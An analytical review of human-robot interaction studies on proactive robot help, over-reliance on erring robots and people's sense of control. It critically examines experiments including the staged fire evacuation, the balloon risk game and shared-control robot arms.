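A household robot can start a chore as well as give advice. *Including Social Expectations for Trustworthy Proactive Human-Robot Dialogue* (Kraus, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of offering such help in an online study, with 163 people in the final analysis. Participants watched interactive first-person videos and chose how to respond to a household robot called Kurt.

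In one scene, the person comes home with groceries. With no proactivity, Kurt waits near the table until the person asks for help. At the notification level, it remarks that they have been shopping and waits for them to ask for help. At the suggestion level, it asks whether it should put the groceries away. At the intervention level, it says it will put them away and begins, although the person can tell it to stop. Each participant saw the same level throughout, except those in a fifth group, whose robot changed its level to suit the scene.

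In a later scene, the phone rings while the person is reading a newspaper. The person thinks aloud that they have not finished the newspaper, so clearing it away would be unwanted help. In the last scene, the person leaves an empty bottle on the table, and help should be welcome. The table shows how often participants asked for the help, agreed to it or let it go ahead. The trust scores come from the end of the study and are relative to each participant's general tendency to trust autonomous systems.

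| Level | Trust score | Help with the unfinished newspaper | Help with the empty bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 65% | 81% |
| Notification | 0.12 | 41% | 81% |
| Suggestion | 0.11 | 23% | 77% |
| Intervention | −0.22 | 20% | 88% |

Trust was lowest for the robot that stepped in, but the evidence that this level reduces trust is weak. An overall test showed a difference among the five groups (p = 0.047), but no two groups differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The robot that changed its level had the highest score, 0.43, so the overall result may reflect that high score as much as the low score of the robot that stepped in. Trust in the robot that stepped in rose significantly between the newspaper scene and the end of the study, which suggests that people judged it by whether its help fitted the situation.

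The newspaper scene is close to a test of over-reliance because the robot's help did not fit what the person wanted. Acceptance was lowest at the intervention level, where it should have been highest if people simply went along with a more proactive robot. Kraus and colleagues suggest that people may be more willing to change their minds when the robot stays in the background and leaves them in control.

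Some of the 65% who asked the waiting robot for help may have been curious, since asking was the only way to see it do anything. The newspaper also belonged to a character in a video, so participants lost nothing if it disappeared. The gap between the waiting and the intervening robot is still too large to be chance. For comparison, the robot that changed its level also waited in this scene, and 54% of its group asked for help, so two groups facing much the same behaviour differed by 11 points.

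### Encouragement to take risks

A robot can also comment on a choice without being asked. Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues tested this in *The Robot Made Me Do It* (2021) with a computer game that psychologists use to measure risk-taking. Players pump up 30 virtual balloons, one after another. Each pump adds a penny to that balloon's winnings, which the player can collect at any time but loses if the balloon bursts first.

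The researchers randomly assigned 180 psychology students to play a balloon-pumping game alone, beside a Pepper robot that was silent after giving the instructions, or beside one that encouraged them to keep pumping. The encouraging robot spoke when a player stopped before 50 pumps or when a balloon burst, with remarks such as "Why did you stop pumping?" Students with this robot pumped about 1.2 times as much as either other group and burst about 1.4 times as many balloons. Students with the silent robot behaved much like those who played alone, so the robot's presence by itself made little difference.

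The reported p-values for pumps and bursts are below 0.001, but they come from a Poisson regression. In its basic form, this method assumes that people vary less than they usually do in this game, so it probably makes the results for pumps look more certain than they are. The researchers tested earnings another way and still found a significant difference. The students who had taken more risks earned 1.20 times as much as those who played alone and 1.16 times as much as those with the silent robot.

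The rules of the game explain why. A balloon was equally likely to burst at any pump from the first to the 128th, so a player who plans to stop after k pumps can expect to earn, in pence,

k × (1 − k/128).

Expected winnings are highest at 64 pumps, at 32 pence. Someone who stops at 30 pumps can expect about 23 pence, and someone who stops at 50 can expect about 30 pence. So the robot gave good advice when it urged people to keep pumping before they reached 50 pumps, at least to anyone who wanted the highest average winnings. The experiment shows that a robot can change how much risk people take, but it does not show that following the robot left them worse off.

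The students' reactions to losses are more worrying. After a balloon burst, those playing alone typically pumped about a fifth less, while those with the encouraging robot did not cut back. Caution after a burst did not help in this game because each balloon's limit was random. But if a loss were a real warning, a robot that talked people out of caution could do harm. The evidence that the encouragement caused the difference is limited, because students with the silent robot did not cut back significantly either.

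*Customisation's impact on strengthening affective bonds and decision-making with socially assistive robots* (Ahmed, Giuliani and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up in which 62 people played 30 balloons alone and then 30 with a small humanoid robot called NAO. The researchers told participants that the robot would learn each person's style of play, but it actually chose at random whether to advise them to pump again or stop.

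People pumped significantly more after the robot advised pumping than after it advised stopping. In interviews, 61% said the robot had influenced them, and 42% thought its predictions were accurate. This is better evidence of over-reliance than the earlier balloon experiment because the advice contained no information, although participants had been misled about that. The robot also gave advice only after participants pressed a "Help" button, which the game required them to do before collecting their points, so the advice was technically requested.

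Ahmed and colleagues also found that people took more risks in the second game, and attribute this to the robot's presence. That explanation conflicts with the result for the silent robot. The design cannot support it either, because nobody played the second game without a robot, and the researchers acknowledge that practice can make people bolder in this task. According to their description, they divided the total number of pumps by the number of balloons that did not burst, so extra bursts alone could have raised the average. These problems do not affect the comparison between the two kinds of advice, which the robot gave at random to the same people.

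### Robots that join a conversation

Language models now let robots make suggestions in open conversation without a fixed script. For *When Should Robots Speak?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Corlade (2026) had groups work with a Pepper robot to brainstorm ways to improve campus life. In some groups, the robot offered ideas when the conversation fell silent or people seemed to be struggling, while in others it spoke only when someone addressed it.

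Participants' sense of personal autonomy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of group. Groups with the proactive robot averaged 7.70 ideas, against 5.80 for the others, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.067). Corlade concludes that unrequested suggestions do not substantially reduce people's sense of autonomy. A non-significant difference alone cannot establish that, and extra ideas in a brainstorm leave people freer to choose than a single recommendation does.

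Average results can also hide opposite reactions. In *When May I Help You?*, Vitry, Maeder and colleagues (2026) found that introverts and people who had used robots before judged proactive and reactive robots differently from other participants. A robot that speaks up at the same moments for everyone may therefore suit some members of a group and bother others.

Some people welcome having a choice made for them. *Relational Appliances* (2026) reports 20 interviews with people who had used a talking robot that recommended snacks from inside a refrigerator. Participants were often unsure what to eat and felt relieved when the robot narrowed the options or picked for them. One said, "I don't have to think about it." Participants also stressed that the final choice was still theirs. They may still have the final say, but people who no longer think about the options exercise little control over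 the choice.

A machine can influence people even when it waits to be asked. Dubiel, Leiva and colleagues (2024) tested a voice assistant, without a robot body, that took food orders and commented on people's choices either unasked or on request. In both cases, people found it more persuasive than an assistant that made no comment, but thought it sounded less confident.

### Asking before acting

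One remedy is for the robot to ask before it acts. *ProVox* (2025) describes a robot that helps with tasks such as packing a child's lunchbox. After each step, a language model proposes the next action towards the goal the person has set. The robot shows the plan on a screen, says it aloud and waits for the person to confirm. In a user study, this robot spent less time idle than a version that only followed instructions. A robot can therefore keep some of the benefit of anticipating while letting the person decide whether it acts.

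A ten-step scale of automation, which Rau and colleagues adapt for robots, distinguishes a robot that acts only if the person approves from one that acts unless the person objects within a limited time. The second robot goes ahead if the person says nothing, so it gives much less protection to someone who is distracted or slow to answer.

When the robot asks also matters. In *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (2025), 200 people said when a coaching robot should ask permission to share their data. Of these, 100 wanted it to ask both beforehand, in private, and again when the occasion came, 99 wanted it to ask only beforehand, and one wanted it to ask only on the occasion. Asking in advance gives people time to think, but a person who agrees in the morning to have coffee ready at four may no longer want it by then.

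Asking prevents unwanted actions better than it prevents influence, because a question such as "Shall I bring you some juice?" already puts one option first. A more open question may leave people freer. In another of Kraus and colleagues' scenes, the drink the person wanted had run out. When the robot only mentioned that there were alternatives, 87% of participants accepted its help, compared with 50% when it recommended a replacement. If people depend more on a robot that consults them, as the shoe-shop ratings suggest, asking may also make them less inclined to question its next recommendation.

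A robot could instead let people make a provisional choice before it gives advice, as the reactive robot did in the shipwreck experiment. People then form their first judgement without the robot's influence, but they are also more likely to keep a wrong choice. The shipwreck robot's advice was nearly always right, so the students who kept more of their own decisions probably made more mistakes.

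## Experiments in which the robot is wrong

Over-reliance shows only when help is wrong, so to measure it, researchers have to make the robot make mistakes. In several such experiments, many people went along with the robot anyway, though it is less clear that they did so out of trust.

### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

Suppose a robot makes 100 offers of help, 80 of them right and 20 wrong. Ana accepts them all. Ben accepts 72 of the right offers and 5 of the wrong ones. Carl pays no attention to the offers and accepts 77 at random. Two rates describe how well each person's acceptance fits the quality of the help:

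over-reliance rate = wrong offers accepted / all wrong offers

under-reliance rate = right offers rejected / all right offers

| Person | Offers accepted | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate | Offers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 20/20 = 100% | 0/80 = 0% | 80 |
| Ben | 77 | 5/20 = 25% | 8/80 = 10% | 87 |
| Carl | 77 | about 77% | about 23% | about 66 |

Ana agrees with the robot most often but never catches a mistake. Ben and Carl agree with it equally often, but only Ben can tell right offers from wrong ones. The overall rate of agreement doesn't show these differences because it combines right and wrong offers, and most offers are right.

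Even the over-reliance rate can be misleading, since people sometimes reach the same wrong answer without help. To account for this, *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a study of AI assistants without robot bodies, had people make their own decision before they saw the AI's answer. It left out cases in which the two already matched and measured how often people switched in the rest.

Accepting help that turns out badly can also be sensible. In the experiment behind *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), robots offer to deliver medicines while the person has other medicines to count. The person can accept or steer the robot by hand. The robot succeeds 75% of the time, and the person cannot know in advance which deliveries will fail. If steering by hand costs c in time and effort and always works, and a failed delivery costs f, accepting is better on average whenever

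0.25 × f < c.

Someone who accepts every offer under these conditions has an over-reliance rate of 100% but may be making the best choice available. The rate is most informative when people have some way to spot the error.

### An emergency guide that had already gone wrong

The best-known experiment with an erring robot involved a staged fire. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot lead 26 people to a conference room. According to co-author Wagner's slides in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, the robot took 13 of them there efficiently and the other 13 by a roundabout route.

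According to Georgia Tech's news release *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke while the participants were in the room with the door closed, and the smoke set off an alarm. When the participants opened the door, they saw the robot, operated by a hidden researcher, pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

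All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it lose its way. With so few people, 13 out of 13 is compatible with a true rate of following from about 75% to 100%, but even 75% would be high for a guide that had already failed.

Following the robot was not clearly a mistake, though, because it was pointing to a real exit and the smoke was in the hallway that led back to the entrance. The main experiment therefore shows that people followed the robot despite its earlier errors, but not that they accepted wrong directions.

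Follow-up trials with 16 more people came closer to that. In some, an experimenter said that the robot had broken down. In others, the robot pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in. Robinette told R&D World (2016) that of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three used the marked exit. The five who did not follow must have been in the follow-up trials, since everyone in the main experiment followed the robot. But Wagner lists only six people in the group that received incorrect directions, too few to estimate how often people would follow them.

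Wagner also notes that participants rated the emergency low on realism, and that most missed the exit sign because they were focusing on the robot. Some may have overlooked the alternative rather than considered and rejected it.

### A faulty home robot with odd requests

*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people would obey a robot when there was no emergency. Forty people came to a house for lunch with a friend, who was supposedly late, and found the friend's robot. It worked properly for some of them, but for the rest it misread their selections and sometimes drove the wrong way.

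The robot then asked each visitor to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and look up a recipe on the friend's laptop, using a password the robot supplied. The University of Hertfordshire's press release *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future* reports that almost 90% followed the robot's instructions. That figure cannot apply to every request, because only 27 of the 40 visitors poured the juice.

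Salem and colleagues found that people rated a faulty robot as significantly less trustworthy than a working one, but there was no clear difference in how often they obeyed each. Trust ratings were therefore a poor guide to what people did, although the study's 40 participants were too few to rule out a moderate effect of faults on behaviour. People's willingness to obey did depend on whether the requested action could be undone.

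A companion paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), sorted the participants' explanations. Twenty-six of the 40 described simply following instructions, as if on autopilot. Eight mentioned that they were in an experiment or said they would not normally act that way, and six expressed regret. The autopilot answers fit over-reliance and ordinary obedience equally well, and the study cannot separate the two because no group received the same requests from a person or a written note.

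### A healthcare robot that contradicts a person's memory

An unrequested reminder is closer to anticipatory assistance than an evacuation order is. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video of a family healthcare robot, filmed from the user's point of view. The user asks the robot to record a training session. The robot does so, then adds that it is 4 p.m. and time for the user's medication. The user remembers the medication being due at 5 p.m.

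Participants had to say what they would do in the user's place. The robot's time won, with 113 votes to 53. One person would have taken no medication, and nine gave some other answer. Participants then gave the most likely reason for the disagreement, and their choices differed sharply with the reason they gave:

| Most likely reason, according to the participant | Participants | Chose the robot's time |
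|---|---|---|
| The user had made a mistake | 63 | 55 (87%) |
| The clocks or the time zone had changed | 16 | 10 (63%) |
| Something to do with the robot | 35 | 16 (46%) |
| Someone else had changed the information | 35 | 12 (34%) |

Nearly half of those who blamed the robot would still have followed it. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign of overtrust. However, they counted updated settings and incorrect information as robot-related reasons along with malfunctions, so the 16 may not all have thought the robot was broken. Participants also chose a time before they explained the disagreement, so some may have picked an explanation to suit their choice.

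A more basic problem is that the video never reveals the correct time, so choosing 4 p.m. can't be counted as an error, whereas accepting one of the 20 wrong offers can. Participants also had to weigh a character's memory, rather than their own, against what a machine said, and they had no medicine to take. People who clearly remember their own doctor's instructions might resist more, while people who often forget things might resist less.

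### An attentive robot that gives wrong answers

*Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that directly measured how often people followed wrong answers. Each of 80 students worked with a robotic dog to search an outdoor area for cubes that would help them decipher a code. A hidden operator made the dog either good or bad at finding useful cubes. The dog was also either attentive or indifferent. The attentive dog followed the student around, did a "happy dance" when the student found a useful cube, and lowered its head when the cube was useless.

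Each student then solved nine puzzles by choosing the missing piece of a pattern from four options. Before the student chose, the dog stood next to its own answer, which was wrong on five of the harder puzzles. The researchers had warned everyone that the dog was still learning and might make mistakes.

Students who had worked with an incompetent, indifferent dog copied its wrong answers less often than those whose dog had been incompetent but attentive. The attentive dog's poor record did not seem to deter students, who followed it about as much as a competent one. The interaction between competence and attentiveness was significant (p = 0.035), but the direct comparison between the two incompetent dogs was borderline (p = 0.05).

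Some of the matching errors were probably the students' own, because the puzzles were hard and nobody solved them without the dog. That could inflate the rate of following in every group but should not create a difference between groups. A better objection is that finding cubes and solving puzzles are different skills, so a student could reasonably have ignored the dog's poor search. But affection does not make the dog better at puzzles either, so this would not explain why attentiveness made a difference.

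### How far people move towards a robot's judgment

All these people could only follow the robot or not. Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021), in *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers*, measured partial influence. Seventy-five people estimated the length of a gap between two dots on a screen, saw a partner's estimate, and could then move their answer towards it. If d is the distance between the two estimates and a is how far the person moved, then

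influence = a / d.

A value of 0 means the person kept their own answer, and 1 means they adopted their partner's. One group of 25 believed their partner was a humanoid robot called iCub, another that it was a computer, and a third that it was another participant. The same algorithm produced the partner's estimates for all three groups.

People moved their answers 35% of the way towards the robot's, 26% towards the computer's and 23% towards the supposed human's. The differences between the robot and each of the other two were statistically significant. They were largest at the start and shrank over the 66 rounds, as one would expect if people began with a high opinion of robots and then adjusted it.

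This is still under-reliance. The partner's estimates were off by about 10% on average, compared with about 20% for the participants' own. If the two sets of errors are independent and have no consistent bias, the most accurate blend gives the partner a weight of roughly

0.20² / (0.20² + 0.10²) = 80%.

Even participants in the robot group gave the robot less than half the credit it deserved. They received no feedback on accuracy and rated themselves as more accurate than their partner, so they did not know how much accuracy they were losing. People can therefore underrate a robot even when they give it more credit than they give a person.

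The comparison between partners also has a weakness, because only the robot group met its partner beforehand. iCub greeted the participants, followed their faces with its gaze and told them they would play a game together. The experiment with the robotic dog makes it plausible that this friendly meeting accounted for some of iCub's extra influence.

### Why people follow a robot that is wrong

The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that Robinette's team considered explanations besides trust. Participants might have felt safe, wanted to be polite or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by changing the relevant part of the situation, because each predicts a different result.

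If people follow a machine because they believe it is competent, they should follow it less when they think it performs badly. Zonca and colleagues found that the less accurate people thought the robot or computer was compared with themselves, the less they moved towards its estimates. They found no such relationship for the supposed human partner. Belief in the machine's ability matters in a calm, repetitive task, but it cannot easily explain why visitors obeyed a home robot they had rated as untrustworthy.

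A deadline alone is not enough to make people ignore a robot's failures. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people had to find their way out of two virtual mazes against the clock, and chose before each maze whether to use a robot guide. When the guide performed badly, the trust they reported fell by 53%, and people who reported trust were much more likely to choose the guide. But they chose before the maze began, with no robot in front of them. Time pressure might still explain the evacuation, since people hurrying through a smoky corridor have less chance to think. The home robot and the medication reminder show that people also go along with a robot when there is no hurry.

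Saving effort is harder to assess as an explanation. Wang and colleagues suggest that it is easier to accept what an automated system says, but they did not vary how much effort checking would take. A direct test would let some participants confirm the medication time at a glance and make others search through records. If effort is the reason, participants should accept more of the robot's mistakes when checking is harder, while their trust in the robot stays the same. Reduced checking by people who work alongside robots would also fit this explanation.

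The clearest evidence of politeness comes from another experiment with the dots. In *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence*, Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021) let the partner revise its own answers in some rounds. When the robot often gave way to the participants' judgment, they lost confidence in its ability but did not move their own answers any less towards its estimates. They knew that the robot could see those answers. This pattern did not appear when the partner was a computer. People may therefore accept a robot's suggestion to avoid snubbing it, even when they doubt that it is right. Comparing answers that the robot can see with private ones would test this further.

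Trust in the experimenters is a problem for every laboratory study, because participants reasonably assume a university will not let a robot harm them or destroy a stranger's post. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) avoided this problem by testing people who did not know they were in a study. A remotely operated robot waited outside locked student dormitories at Harvard and asked passers-by to let it in. Only 3 of 16 people who were alone let it in. When the robot carried a box of cookies and said it was making a delivery, 16 of 21 did.

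So people take risks for a robot outside the laboratory, but they refused a plain robot with no obvious purpose far more often than they refused the home robot. Of the 15 individuals and groups who said they had thought the robot might be a bomb, 13 let it in. However, the experiment measured people's willingness to help a robot, not to accept its help.

*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes a design that would separate more of these explanations. Before the emergency, the robot tells participants that they may leave by any exit and has them lead the way out of a building, so they know that they can complete the study without following it. The robot makes mistakes before and during the emergency. The paper gives no results.

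### Bringing reliance into line with reliability

A remedy should reduce over-reliance without causing too much under-reliance. Suppose a warning stopped Ben from accepting any wrong offers but also made him reject 20 more of the right ones. He would judge 72 offers correctly instead of 87, but researchers who tested the warning only on wrong offers would count it as a success.

Warnings do not seem to be enough to make people judge a robot by its performance alone. Manor and colleagues told every student twice that the dog might make mistakes, and its attentiveness still made up for its poor record. The warnings may have led students to follow fewer wrong answers, but the study had no unwarned group for comparison.

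Explaining where a robot's information comes from affects whom people blame more clearly than whether they follow the robot. One version of Wang and colleagues' robot explained that someone had changed the schedule from an iPad, using the family's shared account. Of the people who saw this version, 22% blamed the user for the disagreement, compared with 50% of those whose robot gave no explanation. Among people who chose one of the two times, 63% followed the robot that explained itself and 73% followed the one that did not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

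Explanations can also increase over-reliance. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, put people in a virtual office with a robot that had just led them in a figure of eight around some cubicles. When an emergency began, a crowd ran one way and the robot pointed the other. In an earlier experiment with the same set-up and a silent robot, 12% followed it and 78% followed the crowd. With messages, the share who followed the robot rose:

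| Robot's message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None (earlier experiment) | 12% |
| Asked people to follow | 22% |
| Asked them to follow "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| Said that it was an emergency robot | 32% |
| Said that it knew the closest exit | 44% |

The increases for the two least informative messages were not statistically significant. The most effective message was no better than the others at guiding people to the right exit, because both exits were equally far away. People could not check the claim. An explanation helps people rely on a robot appropriately only if it sounds less convincing when the robot is wrong.

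Wagner reports that apologies and promises can restore trust after a robot's mistake if the timing is right. But a robot can promise to do better whether or not it has improved. Restoring trust is useful when people have become too wary of a reliable robot, but harmful when their caution is justified.

A more promising approach is to respond to signs that someone trusts the help too much or too little. Among 80 people working with AI assistants, *Adjust for Trust* found more inappropriate reliance when trust was very high or very low, and it proposes that an assistant adapt its help to the user's level of trust. A robot would need to estimate trust without constantly asking for ratings, because frequent requests would remove much of the convenience of unrequested help.

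The timing of errors also matters. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the only way Robinette's team found to stop people following the guide robot was to have it make mistakes during the emergency itself. Earlier mistakes may still count when people get to know a robot over several days. *Evaluating people's perceptions of trust in a robot* (2020) compared severe errors on the first and last days of repeated sessions and found that the loss of trust depended on when the error happened, and that first impressions were important. This is a reason to let people see early on, in harmless tasks, what a household robot gets wrong. The robot could also signal doubt as it acts, while people still have time to stop it.

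### What carries over to unrequested actions

The robots in these experiments gave advice or led the way, and people had to act to follow them. An anticipatory robot often goes ahead unless the person stops it, so someone who is distracted, polite or unwilling to make an effort would accept its mistakes by doing nothing. Over-reliance could therefore be more common with anticipatory robots than with advisers. The attentiveness result also suggests this, since a robot that watches people and responds to their needs is likely to seem attentive however often it guesses wrong.

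Other differences could make over-reliance less common. A person can see that an arm is reaching for the wrong ingredient, whereas someone in a smoky building cannot see which exit is safe. People also know more about what they want to drink than about escape routes.

Few researchers have tested a robot whose unrequested action was wrong, and the closest attempts do not show strong over-reliance. A robot arm that moved towards the candy people were predicted to like least did not make them significantly more likely to take it. When Kraus and colleagues' household robot began to clear away an unfinished newspaper, only 20% of participants let it continue, but they were watching a video and could stop it with a click. Huang and Mutlu's smoothie robot made many wrong predictions, but it waited for the customer's order before grasping anything, so nobody could end up with the wrong fruit by staying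 silent.

A direct test would need a task with known right answers. People could pack a suitcase from a printed list while a robot adds items unasked and gets one in five wrong. The over-reliance rate would be the share of the robot's wrong items still in the suitcase at the end. If another group had to approve each item before the robot packed it, the difference between the groups would show how many mistakes get through because the robot acts first.

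## Laboratory measures of whether people feel in control

Help from machines lowered people's sense of agency, or feeling of control, in some experiments and raised it in others. Much seems to depend on whether people noticed the machine departing from their instructions.

### The comparator model

The comparator model is a leading explanation of the sense of agency. When a person acts, the brain predicts what they will see and feel as a result, then compares this prediction with what happens. If the two match, the person feels that they caused the result. A small mismatch weakens the feeling, and a large one removes it. For example, someone who pushes a joystick left expects a robot arm to go left, so if the arm swings right towards a cup, the movement feels less like their own.

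Psychologists have used the model to explain why some people with schizophrenia feel that someone else is controlling their actions. But it cannot be the whole explanation, as Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) argue in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*. In an experiment they describe, participants kept still in front of a mirror while a helper behind them reached forward and made a series of movements. When participants heard an instruction announcing each movement, they felt some control over the helper's arms.

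People also infer that they were in control when something ends up where they wanted it. Wen and colleagues call this goal-directed inference and argue that it matters more when people cannot easily tell which of their actions had which effect.

The comparator model suits a robot that alters a movement the person has already begun. It is less useful for a robot that moves first, because a person who has given no command has no expected result to compare with the actual one. In most of the experiments below, people were already acting when the help came, so the results are only indirect evidence about help that comes before a person acts.

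### Ratings and perceived time

Researchers distinguish the feeling of agency people have while acting from the judgement of agency they make when they think back over what happened. Researchers measure the judgement with questionnaires, for instance by asking people how strongly they felt in control. The answers are easy to collect, but they may partly reflect how well the task went.

Researchers often measure people's sense of agency, the feeling of being in control, through intentional binding, which is the tendency to perceive an action and its effect as closer together in time when one has caused the effect. *Replicating and Applying a Neuro-Cognitive Experimental Technique in HCI Research* (Coyle, 2013) describes an experiment in which 19 people pressed a button or tapped their own arm and heard a beep 250 milliseconds later. On average, they perceived the gap as about 207 milliseconds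 with the button and about 141 milliseconds with the arm tap. Coyle takes the shorter perceived gap as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

To report the gap they perceive between their action and a beep, people can watch a rotating clock hand and say where it was at each event, or they can estimate the length of the gap directly. With either method, researchers need a baseline, such as the gap people perceive between two beeps when they do nothing.

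*The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes a French team's use of this method in a flight simulator. People had to steer a plane away from a collision, and the computer took over more or fewer of the steps. The more steps it took over, the longer people judged the gap to be between the final key press and the message that they had succeeded. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) reports that their ratings of control also fell.

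The two measures can also disagree. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) had people play a simple game. The player pressed a key, a computer voice said "left" or "right", and a ghost on the screen moved that way to win or lose points. The arrow keys let the player choose the direction, and the space bar made the computer choose at random.

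Whichever keys they used, the 47 people in the analysis underestimated the time between the key press and the voice, but not the time between the voice and the ghost's movement. Afterwards, they mostly said they had caused the movement if they had chosen the direction. If the computer had chosen the direction, they mostly said they had not caused it, even when the move won them points.

Didion and colleagues conclude that people felt agency over the computer's response but not over the final outcome, which goes slightly too far. The researchers used a regression to remove the effect of each gap's length from people's errors, and the errors left after a regression average zero across the whole experiment. A score near zero therefore means that an estimate was typical for the experiment, not that it was accurate. The difference between the two gaps is still real, and the ratings do not depend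 on this calculation. They suggest that someone who names the ingredients of a smoothie will feel responsible for it, while someone who only tells a robot to go ahead may not.

### Doubts about intentional binding

More fundamentally, intentional binding may not measure agency at all. People may perceive any cause and its effect as closer together in time, whoever is responsible. Suzuki and colleagues (2019) tested this in virtual reality in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*. Participants pressed a button, watched a virtual hand press it, or saw it move by itself. They perceived the delay between the press and its effect as equally short whether they or the virtual hand pressed the button, although they reported more agency when they pressed it themselves.

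*Intentional binding* (Wiesing and Zimmermann, 2024) reports a repeat of the experiment with a different result. On average, participants judged the gap to be 271 milliseconds when they pressed the button and 335 when the virtual hand did. Wiesing and Zimmermann suspected that Suzuki and colleagues had missed this difference because they mixed short and long gaps at random, which draws people's estimates towards the middle. But Wiesing and Zimmermann still found the difference when they mixed the gaps themselves, so the disagreement remains unexplained.

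In Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues' *Intentional Binding* (2023), participants pressed a key and then saw a symbol change colour. In one condition, the symbol changed only after the key press. In the other, it had been changing colour all along, so the key press seemed to make no difference. Participants felt responsible for the change only in the first condition, but their estimates of the time between the key press and the colour change did not differ between conditions.

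Earlier experiments seemed to show that binding requires intention, because it disappeared when researchers made a person's finger move, for instance with a magnetic pulse to the brain. Gutzeit and colleagues point out that people could not predict when the pulse would come, and that predictability affects how people perceive time. In *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*, Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024) made the different kinds of event similarly predictable. People perceived the gap as no shorter after moving voluntarily than after something else had moved them.

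If binding and ratings measured the same thing, people who scored high on one would tend to score high on the other. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* reports no such relationship, and the virtual-reality study *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* found it in only one of six conditions. The relationship could be weak even if both measures are sound, because a feeling and a later judgement can differ. But Gutzeit and colleagues' result is harder to explain this way, so a shorter perceived gap is not enough to show that someone feels in control.

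### Sharing control of a robot arm

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, used ratings to study how much help people can get from a robot before they feel less in control. Twenty-four people guided a robot arm to a small can with a joystick, while a computer blended their commands with its own:

a_output = α · a_robot + (1 − α) · a_user

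Here a_user is the person's command, a_robot points straight at the can, and a_output is the direction the arm moves. When α is 0, the person alone determines the direction, and when α is 1, the robot does. Even then, the arm moved only while the person was using the joystick, so they could always stop it.

Each person rated their sense of agency after grasping the can at five values of α: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They did not know which value the researchers had set. Scores on all four questions fell as α rose, with most of the fall in the middle of the range. Scores at 0 and 0.25 did not differ significantly, and neither did scores at 0.75 and 1. A little help may therefore reduce people's sense of agency very little, although the study was too small to rule out a modest loss.

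The robot already knew which object the person was supposed to grasp, so wrong guesses about the goal did not cause the drop in these scores. A robot that has to predict the goal will sometimes pull towards the wrong object, which would probably reduce the sense of agency further.

Collier and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between agency scores and the length of the arm's path. People tended to feel more in control when the arm took a longer path, which counts as worse performance. The relationship is moderate, with one measure statistically accounting for about 27% (0.52 squared) of the variation in the other.

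Raising α both straightened the path and lowered the agency scores, which is enough to produce a correlation even if performing badly does not make people feel in control. The robot was also bound to do well on path straightness because its command always pointed straight at the goal. In some trials with a high α, the path was nearly straight and the person's agency score was still above the neutral point, so people do not always have to give up a sense of control to get a straighter path.

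### An angle that measures disagreement

A robot cannot keep interrupting people to ask whether they feel in control. Collier and colleagues therefore propose that it measure the angle between the person's command and the movement that the arm actually makes:

θ = arctan2(|a_output × a_user|, a_output · a_user)

The function arctan2 converts the cross product and the dot product of the two commands into the angle between them. Suppose the person pushes right, which is (1, 0), while the robot's command is straight ahead, (0, 1), and α is 0.25. The arm then moves in the direction

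0.25 × (0, 1) + 0.75 × (1, 0) = (0.75, 0.25).

The cross product has a size of 0.25 and the dot product is 0.75, so the angle is arctan(0.25 / 0.75), or about 18°. With the same two commands, the angle is 45° at α = 0.5 and about 72° at α = 0.75.

In the experiment, larger average angles went with lower agency scores, as the comparator model predicts. But the angle measures conflict rather than control. If the person happens to push in exactly the direction the robot is set to move, the angle is zero even when α is 1 and the joystick has no effect on the direction. The measure also does not work when the robot moves before the person has given any command, because a_user is then zero and the angle is undefined.

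### A dial that started halfway

In the second part of the experiment, people could set α themselves with a dial while they grasped a bottle or a golf ball. Each person did eight trials, and the dial started at 0.5 every time. In 54% of the 192 trials, the average setting was at or close to 0.5. In two thirds of the trials, the person never changed the setting once the trial had begun.

This could mean people like to share control equally with a robot, or they may just have left the dial where it was. Adjusting it took attention away from steering, and a small adjustment would have achieved little because people had trouble noticing differences in α of less than about 0.2. They may also have taken the starting value as a recommendation. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the default may have biased people, and suspect that the dial was too demanding to use during the task.

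In at least 25 trials, the person must have chosen a setting by moving the dial before starting, because the setting stayed constant in 128 trials but averaged about 0.5 in only 103. People chose nearly full help (an average setting around 1) in 20% of trials and no help (a setting of 0) in 5%. Evidently people do not always want the setting that makes them feel most in control. However, in a three-week study that Collier and colleagues mention, people with spinal cord injuries were more satisfied with manual control despite the extra effort.

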